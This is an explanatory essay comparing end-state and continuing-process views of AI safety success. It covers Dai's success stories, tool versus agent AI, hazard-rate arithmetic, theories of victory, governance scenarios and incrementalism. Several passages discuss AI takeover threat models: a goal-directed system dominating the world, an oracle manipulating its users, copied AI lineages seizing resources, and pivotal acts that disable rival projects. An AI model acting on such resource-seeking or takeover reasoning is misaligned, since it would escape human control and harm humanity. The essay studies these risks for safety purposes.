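# AI safety success as an end state or as a continuing process

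## The success stories and the objection to them

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Researchers disagree about what success would mean. Some describe an end state, a condition of the world that counts as success once reached, such as one where a benevolent machine governs or nobody can build a dangerous machine any more. Others take the process view, that success means continuing to detect and correct problems rather than reaching a specified condition. Before 2020, much of this discussion used short scenarios. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote regularly on online AI safety forums, collected five scenarios in which a line of AI safety work contributes to a good outcome, which he called "success stories". Critics now object that such scenarios misdirected the field's strategy.

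### Why researchers asked what success would look like

The early literature dealt mostly with failure. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would far surpass human intelligence. Researchers now use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and they dispute whether it will be fast or slow, smooth or abrupt. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, reconstruct the case for alarm as it stood in 2014. In this argument, a jump in progress produces a generally capable, goal-directed system able to dominate the rest of the world. Almost any goal leads to catastrophe, because it gives the system a reason to keep gathering resources. Building such a system therefore ends in disaster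 unless the designers are very careful.

If that argument is right and one system will dominate the world soon after somebody switches it on, then a good outcome depends on what sort of system it is, and describing success means describing that system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, set out to design a "Friendly AI" whose actions would be, on the whole, benevolent and good for humanity. He later proposed that it should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agree. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012, at first intended to build the system itself. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that it had seemed a real possibility that MIRI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) well ahead of any other group. In the Oxford Martin School's description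 of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, success also depends on a single decisive moment, and the question is how to achieve "a controlled detonation".

### Four kinds of machine, and the case for the tool

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Bostrom sorted the candidate machines into four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, pursuing broad and possibly very long-range aims. A tool is a system whose designers did not intend it to show goal-directed behaviour. Katja Grace's notes for her online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 15*, record two of Bostrom's cautions. Each machine could more or less emulate the others, so they differ as approaches to control but hardly at all in what they could ultimately do. It is also not obvious which is safest.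 Another reader's notes, *From Superintelligence*, give considerations on each side. Builders can fully confine an oracle, but they can only partly confine a genie and cannot confine a sovereign at all, and they have to get a sovereign right on the first try. But an oracle or a genie gives its operator enormous power and does little to guard against that operator's foolishness, whereas no human operator can hijack a sovereign once it is running.

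Bostrom had been considering oracles as an interim step for some time. In a 2005 mailing-list message, *Re: Passive AI*, he suggested that the goal of answering a question would be easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world according to humanity's wishes. His example was a request for the most accurate answer, on ten printed pages, that given circuits and information sources could produce in five seconds. People could then ask the oracle how best to build more ambitious AI, or just ask it for cancer drugs. He thought this was preferable to launching a world-transforming system at once and hoping it went well, though he declined to call it his settled preference. He also admitted that whoever held the right to ask questions would be very powerful.

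Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* he pointed to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and which has no reason to trick a user who would prefer another. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data, and differ only in the next step. The agent carries out the action, while the tool shows the user the recommended action, its likely intermediate effects and the alternatives that also score well. Since programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, Karnofsky thought they could probably do the same with AGI. He also thought a tool-AGI might help people think about Friendly AI so effectively that all earlier theory on it would become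 moot. If the institute instead built an AGI with a supposedly Friendly goal, he put the chance of a disastrous result above 90 percent, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people alive had checked the argument for it, because complex plans usually fail "when unaccompanied by feedback loops".

Grace's notes for the following week, *Superintelligence 16*, summarise several of the many replies. Yudkowsky answered that a non-catastrophic tool is not easy to specify formally either. Others answered that it is hard to make a machine communicate possibilities clearly, or that a single agent-like AI is enough to cause the trouble. Bostrom worried that a sufficiently powerful search for plans is already close to having a goal. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists ways an oracle might go wrong, such as steering its users towards easy questions and simplifying the world to predict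 it better. Grace added that a tool keeps a human in every decision, so if humans are slow and scarce beside the machines, there will be strong economic pressure to remove them. This seems the hardest reply to answer, because even if Karnofsky was right about the engineering, a perfectly safe tool can still lose out to somebody else's agent.

### Dai's five stories

By 2019, researchers had a fair number of machines but agreed less on what they were for. Dai complained that people in the field described their long-term goal as building "safe and efficient AIs", or something similar, without all meaning the same thing. He thought that asking for their success stories would clarify their actual research aims and make it easier to compare the ambition and difficulty of different lines of work. He credited the phrase "success stories" to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Dai did not claim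 that his list was complete. He included stories he had heard over the years, roughly in the order he first heard them, and invited more.

The oldest success story is the Sovereign Singleton, also called Friendly AI. In this story, an autonomous, superhumanly intelligent AGI takes over the world and optimises it according to a direct or indirect specification of human values.

In the Pivotal Tool story, people use an oracle or a "task AGI" for one pivotal act, meaning a limited action by one actor with large enough effects to move humanity off a dangerous path. The machine then stops and waits for further instructions. (Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, equates a task AGI with Bostrom's genie.) The discussion under Dai's post mentioned two examples of pivotal acts: disabling the computing hardware of every rival AGI project, and copying fifty safety researchers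 into software that runs a thousand times faster than they think. A machine must be useful as well as harmless to fill this role. Arbital describes an oracle that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. People might well be able to build it safely, but nobody can see how to use it to save the world.

The Corrigible Contender is an AGI that accepts correction from its users. It has no long-term preferences of its own and acts on its understanding of the short-term preferences of some person or group. It has to compete effectively with many similar AGIs that serve others, and with any unaligned AGIs, for resources and eventually for influence over the whole future.

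In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, the world's powers agree to limit the development or deployment of AI, which gives safety researchers time to work out how to build a very safe and highly capable AGI. Meanwhile, people use limited and relatively safe systems to cure diseases and solve pressing scientific problems. Dai thought he got this story from Shah, who replied that it sounded like him, but with a different emphasis. In Shah's version, humans stay in charge and use norm-following AI to make better decisions and better technology. He left open how much global coordination that would take. If people still wanted an autonomous AI to pursue their values without supervision, they could work out those values over a period of reflection, solve the remaining technical problem and build it then.

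The last story is the Research Assistant. A project slightly ahead of its competitors widens its lead by building AIs to help with safety or capability research. The assistant could be an oracle, an imitation of a human researcher, or a narrow system that only earns money for more computing power and staff.

Dai then compared the five on seven points:

| Point of comparison | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Interim Improver | Research Assistant |
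|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the AI | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Difficulty of the safety work | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Human-safety reliance | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability advantage needed | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Trade-off of capability for safety tolerated | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Strong global coordination assumed | No | No | No | Yes | No |
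| Access controlled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Autonomy is the opposite of keeping a human in the loop. The difficulty row gives Dai's estimate, which he called subjective, of how hard the safety problems are that researchers would have to solve for each story to come true. Reliance on human safety is also subjective, and readers found it the most obscure of the seven. It measures how much the outcome depends on the people involved being safe themselves, or on somebody fixing the ways in which they are not. One commenter illustrated it with examples from an earlier post by Dai, in which AIs might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, offer them options that some part of their motivation cannot resist, or give them moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

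The other four rows concern the world around the AI. The capability advantage is the lead that the safe AI must have over other agents. Safety measures often make an AI less capable than an unaligned one built with similar resources, and "yes" in the trade-off row means the story can still come true despite this loss of capability. Strong global coordination means coordination to stop unaligned competitors from arising. Controlled access means only a small number of people get to use the AI.

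The Pivotal Tool column shows how the rows are related. Dai explained his rows but seldom the individual cells, so his reasoning was probably something like this. Autonomy is low because the machine performs one task and stops. The safety problem is of medium difficulty because the designers must get a bounded task right but need not specify human values in full. Reliance on human safety is high because people choose the act and still have the machine afterwards. The project needs a large lead because an act meant to stop every rival may well fail against one that is nearly as strong. Dai himself gave this lead as the reason for the "yes" on trade-offs, since a project far enough ahead can accept a weaker and safer system, and no competitor is left after the act to exploit the weakness. Global coordination is unnecessary because the act achieves what coordination would have achieved. Access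 is restricted because the machine is too powerful for its owners to let just anybody use it.

One commenter disputed the third of these cells and would have rated the reliance on human safety as low. He pictured highly competent and careful people giving a command such as shutting down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible, after which the worrying cases would not come up. The reply was that he had assumed safe humans, which affects how likely the problem is but not how much depends on human safety. Arbital's account of task AGI, also cited in the exchange, supports Dai's rating. The temptation to misuse power lasts for as long as anyone uses a task AGI, whereas with a sovereign it falls mainly in the development phase.

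### How many of the five are end states

The Sovereign Singleton is certainly an end state. Once a machine with the right values runs the world, no safety work remains, and researchers probably could not do any if it did. None of the other four success stories is as clearly an end state.

The Pivotal Tool removes a danger, but possibly not for good. A commenter quoted Arbital's description of the leading example, an act that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising and "in the nice case" does so only temporarily. Someone replying in the same discussion asked what happens the day after, when an extremely powerful AI takes human commands, many people and governments want to get hold of it, and somebody's unilateral action has just destabilised world politics. The story doesn't cover this. The Corrigible Contender describes an ongoing contest in which people keep their influence as long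 as their machines remain competitive and keep accepting correction. One could call that a state of the world, but somebody has to keep maintaining it.

The remaining two are stages by Dai's own account. He called one of them interim, and wrote that the other, the Research Assistant, can help pave the way to one of the "other, more definitive success stories". So it would be unfair to describe his list as five utopias. But by calling some stories "more definitive", he ranks them by how final they are. An interim arrangement is on the list because it leads to something final. By that standard, a world that kept catching its mistakes indefinitely, without ever reaching a final state, would have no obvious place on the list.

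The stories Dai left out bear on the same point. He dropped two, the Sovereign Contender and the Corrigible Singleton, because they recombine features of the others and space was short. He also dropped Comprehensive AI Services, which *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) had just proposed and in which many bounded AI services take the place of one general agent. Dai found it hard to picture this clearly enough as a success story to fill in its column, and he was not sure whether any safety researchers were aiming for it. The column is hard to fill in because rows such as autonomy and capability advantage apply to a single AI, which Drexler's model doesn't have. The only candidate without a central AI was thus also the one Dai could not fit into the table, though a parenthesis in a forum post can't support much of a conclusion.

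### The objection

Parts of the objection predate Dai's list, including Karnofsky's remark about feedback loops. Karnofsky also doubted that AI would arrive in a "discrete jump", since specialised systems were already overtaking people in one domain after another. A participant in Grace's reading group complained that Bostrom dwelt too much on final goals, which people knew too little to formulate, and proposed discussing the route and how to steer along it. Neither was attacking success stories as such, and Karnofsky himself favoured a particular kind of AI.

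Present-day critics go further and argue that AI safety is a continuing process with no end point. In their view, developers release one system after another, argue each time that the new one is safe enough, then find and correct their mistakes, while laws and institutions adapt. The critics say that people who begin by imagining how it all ends will prepare for a moment that may never come and neglect the work that has to be done every year. Whether the stories influenced anyone's decisions is a separate, factual question.

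## The case for defining success as an end state

A person can define AI safety success as an end state without believing in a benevolent ruling machine. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), written by Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock for the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes existential security as the end state and leaves open which machines, if any, bring it about. Existential security means that AI poses no more than a negligible existential risk, either permanently or at least until people have had time to plan the future carefully. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction, a collapse with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. Katzke and Bullock take the term "theory of victory" from warfare and use it to mean a described end state together with a plausible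 strategy for reaching it.

### What a destination is for

Katzke and Bullock think AI governance has often worked from lists of things to avoid, such as loss of control or catastrophic misuse, with a separate account of how each could happen. They expect it to be easier to bring about one described outcome than to avoid several. They compare this to how chess beginners, instead of studying every opening trap, often learn the London system, a standard arrangement of pieces they can set up without thinking much about the opponent's replies. But the London system covers only the first few moves and leaves the final position open, so the comparison supports having positive goals, though not especially distant ones. Chess players also settled on the London system after a great many games, and there have been no earlier transitions to advanced AI to learn from.

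The other benefit Katzke and Bullock claim is coherence, which is more plausible. A measure against one threat can undermine a measure against another, and two organisations can pursue incompatible end states for years without noticing. One commenter on their post, for example, thought that only a single AI-backed authority could work, considered many steps towards defensive technology counterproductive for building it, and wanted to persuade people to drop the defensive approach for now. A funder would want to know about that disagreement before backing both sides. But where no theory of victory is clearly best, Katzke and Bullock recommend work that would help several of them, such as raising public awareness or strengthening governance organisations. Somebody with no end state in mind would probably choose much the same projects.

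Their criteria are more demanding. The end state must reduce existential risk to a negligible level and keep it there or lower for a very long time. It must not be obviously bad, and it must keep humanity's options open so that people can spend a long period working out what relationship with AI they want. The strategy must be plausible, which rules out a plan for every major laboratory to stop at once voluntarily. It must also include actions somebody can take, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. Since nobody knows how soon powerful AI will arrive or how hard the safety problems are, the theory should work across a range of timelines and levels of difficulty, which in practice probably means a set of conditional plans.

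Dai's Sovereign Singleton does badly by these criteria. It may be secure forever, but if its designers got its values slightly wrong, nobody can correct the mistake later.

### Why a little risk every year adds up

Katzke and Bullock consider the objection that risk management is a continual process in which risk is never negligible. They answer that this is not good enough for existential risk, because any non-negligible risk makes a catastrophe all but certain, given enough time. In most safety work, people can investigate an accident, repair the damage and carry on, but nobody can do that after an existential catastrophe, so the process has to succeed every time.

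People made the same argument about nuclear weapons in the 1980s. In *Nuclear War*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman compared deterrence to a daily game of Russian roulette. A player whose revolver has 600 chambers and one bullet has about a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month. He might last several years, but the extra chambers only postpone his death. Hellman concluded that cutting the world's arsenals from 50,000 weapons to 25,000 would not be enough, because the small daily chances of accident and escalation make nuclear war "virtually inevitable" over a century.

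A hazard rate makes the argument exact. It is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Call it h(t). The chance of getting through a very short interval dt is 1 − h(t)dt, and multiplying these chances over all the intervals from now until time T gives the probability of surviving until T:

S(T) = exp(−∫h(t)dt), where the integral runs from 0 to T.

This is a standard result in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives it in a few lines. The probability of survival depends only on the integral, the total hazard up to time T. At a constant 1 percent a year, the total after a century is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the risk of catastrophe is about 63 percent. The chance of surviving a thousand years at that rate is about 1 in 22,000.

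If the rate starts at the same 1 percent a year but halves every ten years, its total over all future time is 0.01 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.144, which gives a risk of about 13 percent. (If the rate instead stays flat for each decade and then halves at once, the total is 0.2 and the risk is about 18 percent.) Most of this risk falls in the first few decades, and after a century the rate is about a thousandth of what it was. People in this world will probably never suffer a catastrophe, even though the risk never reaches zero and they never stop working to reduce it.

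A continual process is certain to fail eventually if its hazard rate stays above some fixed level, however low. A process can suffice if the total hazard over time stays small, but a falling rate alone does not guarantee that. If each halving of the rate takes twice as long as the one before, the rate falls towards zero, but the total hazard grows without limit and a catastrophe is still certain eventually.

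| Hazard rate | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years | Risk over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% a year | 63% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| Constant 0.1% a year | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% a year at first, halving after 10 years, then after another 20, then 40, and so on | 21% | 37% | 100% |
| 1% a year at first, halving every 10 years | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The second row is a problem for Katzke and Bullock's definition of an end state, which requires an expected time to failure of "several hundreds or thousands of years". A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year gives an expected time of 1,000 years, so it would apparently meet the definition, although it carries a 10 percent risk in the first century. By their own argument against continual processes, it should not qualify. After about 144 years, it has also accumulated more risk than the process in the last row ever will. They could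 fairly reply that their definition only requires security lasting long enough to plan the future carefully. But then the end state is a long stage, and somebody still has to deal with the remaining risk while it lasts.

Ord's account of existential security, which Michael Aird quotes in *What is existential security?* (2020), already allows for a process. Ord describes a place where risk "is low and stays low". At a steady risk of 1 percent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, humanity would have a slightly over 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord proposes a strict risk budget for the whole future, which the generations would have to share.

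Aird adds that the rate does not have to keep falling if it is already low enough. If some external limit, such as the death of the last stars, would end everything in a trillion years anyway, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1 percent. Nobody knows how to get AI risk that low, but people have lived with a low and fairly steady extinction risk before. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that natural extinction risks must be below about 1 in 1,000 per century, or humanity would probably not have survived 2,000 centuries of them. At that upper limit, the risk over the next thousand years is about 1 percent, which most people would surely accept, though over a million years extinction would be nearly certain.

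The political scientist Joseph Nye, in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), disputes the roulette comparison. The scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was a mathematical certainty, and no such war came. Nye thinks human conflict is more like loaded dice, where one throw changes the odds on the next. He says nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962. He cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, that if the risk is 1 percent this year and falls by a fifth every year, the total risk for all time is 5 percent. Nye also doubts that people today should add up risks over thousands of years on behalf of descendants whose values they can't know. He thinks people today owe each generation roughly equal chances of survival.

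His point about loaded dice is compatible with the formula, since h(t) may depend on everything that has happened so far, but it undermines the assumption of a constant rate, on which the claim of inevitability rests. Still, the absence of nuclear war so far is weaker evidence than it looks. At a constant risk of 1 percent a year, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 to 2026.

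### What would have to bring the rate down

The process view needs a reason to expect risk to fall at something like the assumed rate of halving every ten years. In the passages Aird quotes, Ord says a steady decline may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Some work reduces risk in every later period, such as learning more about the risks, making civilisation more patient and prudent, or building good institutions, so constant effort could keep lowering the risk. There may also be a limited number of new man-made dangers, which would run out if technology reached a ceiling.

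*Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a more everyday example. A hard drive has a 50 percent chance of surviving each year, and its owner adds one more independent copy of the data every year. In the second year the data are lost only if two copies fail, in the third only if three do, and so on. The data then have about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever, the same as a single drive's chance of surviving 1.79 years. The owner never stops adding copies, but the total risk is finite. This depends on the copies failing independently. Several safeguards on an AI system would not reduce risk in the same way if one mistaken assumption could defeat them all.

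Economic growth may instead raise the hazard rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by transformative AI in which nobody mitigates existential risk. In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises linearly when consumption grows exponentially. The total hazard then grows roughly with the square of time, which is worse than under the constant rate that worried Hellman. In another version, the rate levels off at a ceiling, so it is effectively constant in the long run. These are modelling assumptions, not measurements, but they show that the rate won't decline by itself.

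One can think of the yearly hazard from AI as the number of dangerous new systems multiplied by the chance that each causes a catastrophe. If the number of systems doubled every year, the chance per system would have to fall by more than half every year for the hazard to decline. Developers would have to apply what they learned from each system to the next, and someone would have to keep guarding against the dangers of old models, since anyone with a copy can bring them back.

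### Whether a smooth takeoff would be enough

The 2025 online essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that the danger would return even if the first years went well. It assumes that the first superintelligent systems are somewhat nice, that experiments on systems near human level are fairly informative about what comes next, and that people control somewhat superhuman systems well enough to build defences against runaway self-improvement. It also assumes that an agreement protects Earth, but that nobody fully solves alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that suit people, or achieves a global halt or a globally controlled takeoff. The author guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, about 10 to 80 years later. Others might become digital copies without clearly consenting, or have to leave their humanity behind faster than they would like.

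The mechanism is selection among digital minds, which are easy to copy and modify. In a world without a dominant authority, at least one lineage of them will try to seize as many resources as it can, and its descendants will inherit the habit. While the solar system still has untapped resources, the other lineages can be generous without falling behind. Once those resources run out, any lineage that diverts resources from expansion, for example by leaving sunlight for a planet full of humans, loses ground to those that don't. Later generations of AIs, and not just the first, therefore have to be nice despite this pressure.

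The author also expects all this to happen fast, with hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time in one calendar year. That would greatly raise the hazard rate per calendar year. At a thousand subjective years per calendar year, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per subjective year comes to 1 percent annually.

The essay is aimed at people who expect to muddle through. The political scientist Charles Lindblom used "muddling through" to mean making policy by small, revisable steps without first agreeing on final goals. The essay uses it more loosely to mean business continuing roughly as usual, only faster. The author thinks muddling through is safe only with near-perfect safeguards, which must be in place before AIs that care nothing for people dominate the solar system. In the comments, however, the author allows that people might muddle through into such safeguards and admits to having no plan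 that does not look like muddling through in some sense, so there is much less to disagree about than the title suggests.

In what is probably the best reply, a commenter argued that someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen mills, ships and trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. Any detailed plan made that year for a permanently good future would have failed, and would probably have done harm wherever it partly succeeded. The commenter saw no alternative to muddling through, but did not claim that it was likely to work. The commenter also feared that an authority strong enough to provide permanent safeguards would become an inescapable tyranny. The author agreed that nobody could have reasoned all the way through the industrial revolution, but thought that people could still have worked out some constraints on what made sense to do.

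Other replies in the same discussion challenge individual steps of the argument. One is that AIs could turn out to be aligned even if nobody had a solution that justified confidence in advance, a position the author says the essay does not address. Another is that if a region of space can be defended against any attacker, people outcompeted by the expanding lineages would lose the rest of the universe but not their lives. A third is that superintelligent AIs might foresee the selection and agree to stop it, which the author accepts as a real solution if they act early enough. The author is also very uncertain and calls the starting assumptions very unrealistic because they are too generous. I think this leaves only a conditional claim.

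If no authority can restrain the expanding lineages and attack beats defence in the long run, a smooth start does not keep the hazard rate low.

### The end states on offer

If humanity needs lasting safeguards, somebody has to say what they would be. Katzke and Bullock examine three candidates without choosing among them.

The first is a moratorium, in which countries jointly prevent AI development beyond some threshold indefinitely. If it holds, it gives security from AI risk, and later generations can lift it once they have robust safeguards. But everyone with a reason to build advanced AI has a reason to cheat, and enforcing the moratorium would take strong international institutions that control computing power. A commenter on the post noted that better algorithms will let smaller machines do more, so a permanent ban might eventually have to cover personal computers and phones. The same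 commenter thought controlling data centres alone would probably be enough for a temporary ban of 10 or 20 years. This makes a moratorium much easier to imagine as a stage than as an end state.

The AI Leviathan is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that can stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Several countries might create it by agreement, or the first developer might impose it alone, which would be a pivotal act. It would solve the enforcement problem, but any mistake in building it could be permanent, and if it stays under human control, malicious or foolish people might gain that control. Katzke and Bullock say it isn't worth building if the first such system is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. This looks like a slip, because if both failures are equally bad, the chance of bad goals should be compared with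 the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose the chance of bad goals is 30 percent and the chance of a successful moratorium is 20 percent. Under their rule, the Leviathan isn't worth building, even though it has a 70 percent chance of working and the moratorium has only a 20 percent chance.

Katzke later helped to describe another problem with the unilateral route. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states put their survival first, racing raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the system and of undermining liberal democracy.

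The last candidate is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum. Governments and companies would speed up defensive technologies, such as cybersecurity and pandemic protection, until the defensive uses of AI permanently outpace the offensive ones. This keeps humanity's options open, but private companies have little incentive to do it carefully, and it is not always clear in advance whether a technology will favour attack or defence. Katzke and Bullock suspect that it works better as a complement to another theory of victory. It is also an odd end state, because somebody has to keep developing defences for them to stay ahead, and a supporter of the process view could adopt the whole programme unchanged.

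The moratorium and the Leviathan both have nuclear predecessors. After 1945 Albert Einstein and, at one point, even Edward Teller called for world government, and Niels Bohr had tried to bring the Americans and the Soviets together to avoid an arms race. Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, with one or two brief wars if necessary. Einstein rejected preventive war because even victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the victors policing the Soviet Union for generations. Neither plan came about. Katzke and Bullock say the world still lacks existential security from nuclear weapons, since deterrence works only if the nuclear powers keep behaving rationally enough.

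Katzke and Bullock think AI is a harder problem than nuclear weapons in some ways. It has many peaceful uses, so there are more reasons to build it, and thieves can copy a trained model. But AI can defend against attacks, while a nuclear weapon can only deter them. A country might also hold back from building AI for fear of losing control of it, a fear that never applied to the bomb. The nuclear record doesn't clearly support defining success as an end state, though. Some of the best-known scientists of the twentieth century clearly described the end states they wanted and didn't achieve them, while the successes that Katzke and Bullock mention, such as limits on proliferation, smaller arsenals and an end to tests of ever larger bombs, came piecemeal.

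### The comparison with a light touch

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare end states and the present course side by side. They belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team and give the team's views, not those of the institute as a whole. Their preferred scenario starts with an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and leads to a Halt that could last decades. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development everywhere. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in charge and little government intervention. In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep one another's AI projects slow by threatening to disrupt them. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four risks:

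| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

They judge the risk unacceptable in every scenario except the Halt. Light-Touch is the closest of the four to a process with no agreed destination, and they have not seen a credible story in which it stays stable. They expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to national security. Until then, companies race one another, foreign states steal their models, and openly released models help malicious people build weapons.

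Barnett and Scher consider three ways Light-Touch might end well. One actor could gain a decisive lead and take control of AI development, but this would carry the dangers of the National Project. Defensive technology could make other people's AI harmless, but they doubt this would work against biological weapons, which seem much easier to use than to stop. Or the United States and China could agree to monitor each other and raise their systems' capabilities slowly. They argue that all three endings require alignment to be fairly easy.

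Defenders of a lighter touch reply that many competing projects would spread power more evenly than one national project. Barnett and Scher report this argument but call the net effect unclear, because AI may produce great inequality anyway and having many developers does not prevent a power grab. A stronger objection is that the table's ratings, which follow from the team's own analysis, describe each scenario as if it had already come about. The difficulty of achieving a Halt appears in a separate list of drawbacks and does not affect the four risk ratings, so readers can infer little from a low rating about what happens to a world that attempts a Halt and fails. The verdict on Light-Touch is also evidence only against a process with weak institutions. The slow, mutually monitored path that Barnett and Scher discuss as a possible ending is a much more careful process.

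The Halt is not an end state either. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks and largely leave the question of how development would resume for later. They also ask how the world could reach a state with no significant yearly risk of human extinction after a successful National Project, but they mark that question as not yet concrete enough for a specific research project.

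## The case for treating success as a continuing process

Supporters of the process view think that all serious plans leave their last stage for later, though such plans look unfinished to anyone who defines success as an end state. Lindblom made the same argument about ordinary government in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and most later arguments resemble his.

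### Lindblom's two methods

Lindblom imagined an official in charge of policy on inflation. Under what he called the root method, the official lists every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and ranks them. He rates each possible outcome by how well it serves these values. He then compares every possible policy, from abolishing markets to removing all public controls, using whatever economic theory covers such extremes, and picks the best.

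Under the branch method, the official starts with the goal of keeping prices level, adds perhaps one or two others, and ignores most of what society values. He compares a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one, relying on experience more than theory. He expects to get part of what he wanted, along with some effects he didn't want, and to return to the problem later.

Lindblom thought the root method could work only on fairly simple problems. On a complex one, officials would have to find out what everybody in society values and then calculate how much of each value is worth giving up for more of another, which nobody has the time or information to do. Asking people wouldn't settle it, because they disagree, and many can't say how much unemployment they would accept to keep prices stable until they face a particular choice. Officials therefore have to work out what they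 value while they compare policies, not beforehand.

This changes what counts as a good policy. According to the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a set of teaching notes on the article, a policy is good under the root method if it is the best means to an agreed end, while under the branch method it is enough that different analysts agree on the policy, even if they want it for different reasons. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance in the United States, which liberals could support because it strengthened federal welfare and conservatives because it weakened union demands for private pensions. Katzke and Bullock came close to the branch method's test when they recommended work that would help several theories of victory at once.

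Small steps also make mistakes easier to handle. A new step resembles earlier ones, so officials have some idea of what it will do. They can check each forecast before making the next, and they can often undo a mistake fairly quickly. The University of Utah notes recommend building measures of success and review dates into a programme from the start, and keeping future options open until people understand the situation better.

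The obvious objection is that officials who ignore most values and most policies will miss something important. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later review of Lindblom's ideas, gives his reply that every important interest has a watchdog, and that bargaining among these watchdogs often leads society to take more values into account than any single planner could. This describes farm subsidies reasonably well, but it is less convincing for existential risk, since the people with the most to lose haven't been born and have no lobby. Lindblom admitted that his method could overlook an excellent policy because no chain of small steps led to it. He also assumed that there would be a next step, which an existential catastrophe would prevent.

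### Services, norms and people in charge

Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, the model that Dai couldn't fit into his table, describes a kind of AI that people could manage in small steps. Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from how engineers already develop AI. They choose a task, then design, train, test and release a system for it, and they are automating one part of this work after another. Each finished system provides a service, which is a bounded task done with limited time and computing power. Because developing new services is itself a service, the collection could grow until it did anything people wanted at a superhuman level, without any single system that pursued long-term goals of its own or rewrote itself.

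To plan a railway, for instance, people might ask one service for several designs, have others look for faults and forecast costs, and then choose a design themselves. Nobody ever switches on a single machine that decides the future. Testers can examine each service separately, and engineers can replace one that fails while the rest keep running. Drexler didn't claim this would automatically be safe, since people could misuse the services or use them to build the unified agent he thought unnecessary. He also didn't assume progress would be slow, since automated AI research might speed it up enormously.

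Grace's point about tools also applies here, because customers will want an integrated agent if it works faster than a set of services with people choosing between them. Companies now sell a single general model for thousands of tasks rather than a separate system for each, although developers can still limit what the model may do in any one job. Drexler's model probably works better as a description of what people could build than as a prediction of what they will build.

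Rohin Shah's proposal for norm-following AI, which leaves humans in charge of the overall trajectory, includes a clear reason for not planning an end state. In a 2019 post on following human norms, he reasoned that people will probably be fine if they can keep learning and building better AI systems. An AI system then doesn't have to do exactly what people want, as long as it doesn't fail so badly that the learning stops. Shah expected ordinary research to keep making AI better at knowing what to do, so he wanted safety researchers to concentrate on what it must not do.

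Norms suit this purpose because they mostly forbid things. Shah also thought AI systems might learn some norms from the state of the world. If a robot finds an unbroken vase in a busy room, it can infer that people have taken care not to knock it over.

Shah's standard for the process view is to do nothing that would end the process. This is more demanding than it sounds because risk accumulates over the years, so the learning must also reduce the risk each year fast enough to keep the total small.

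### AI as normal technology

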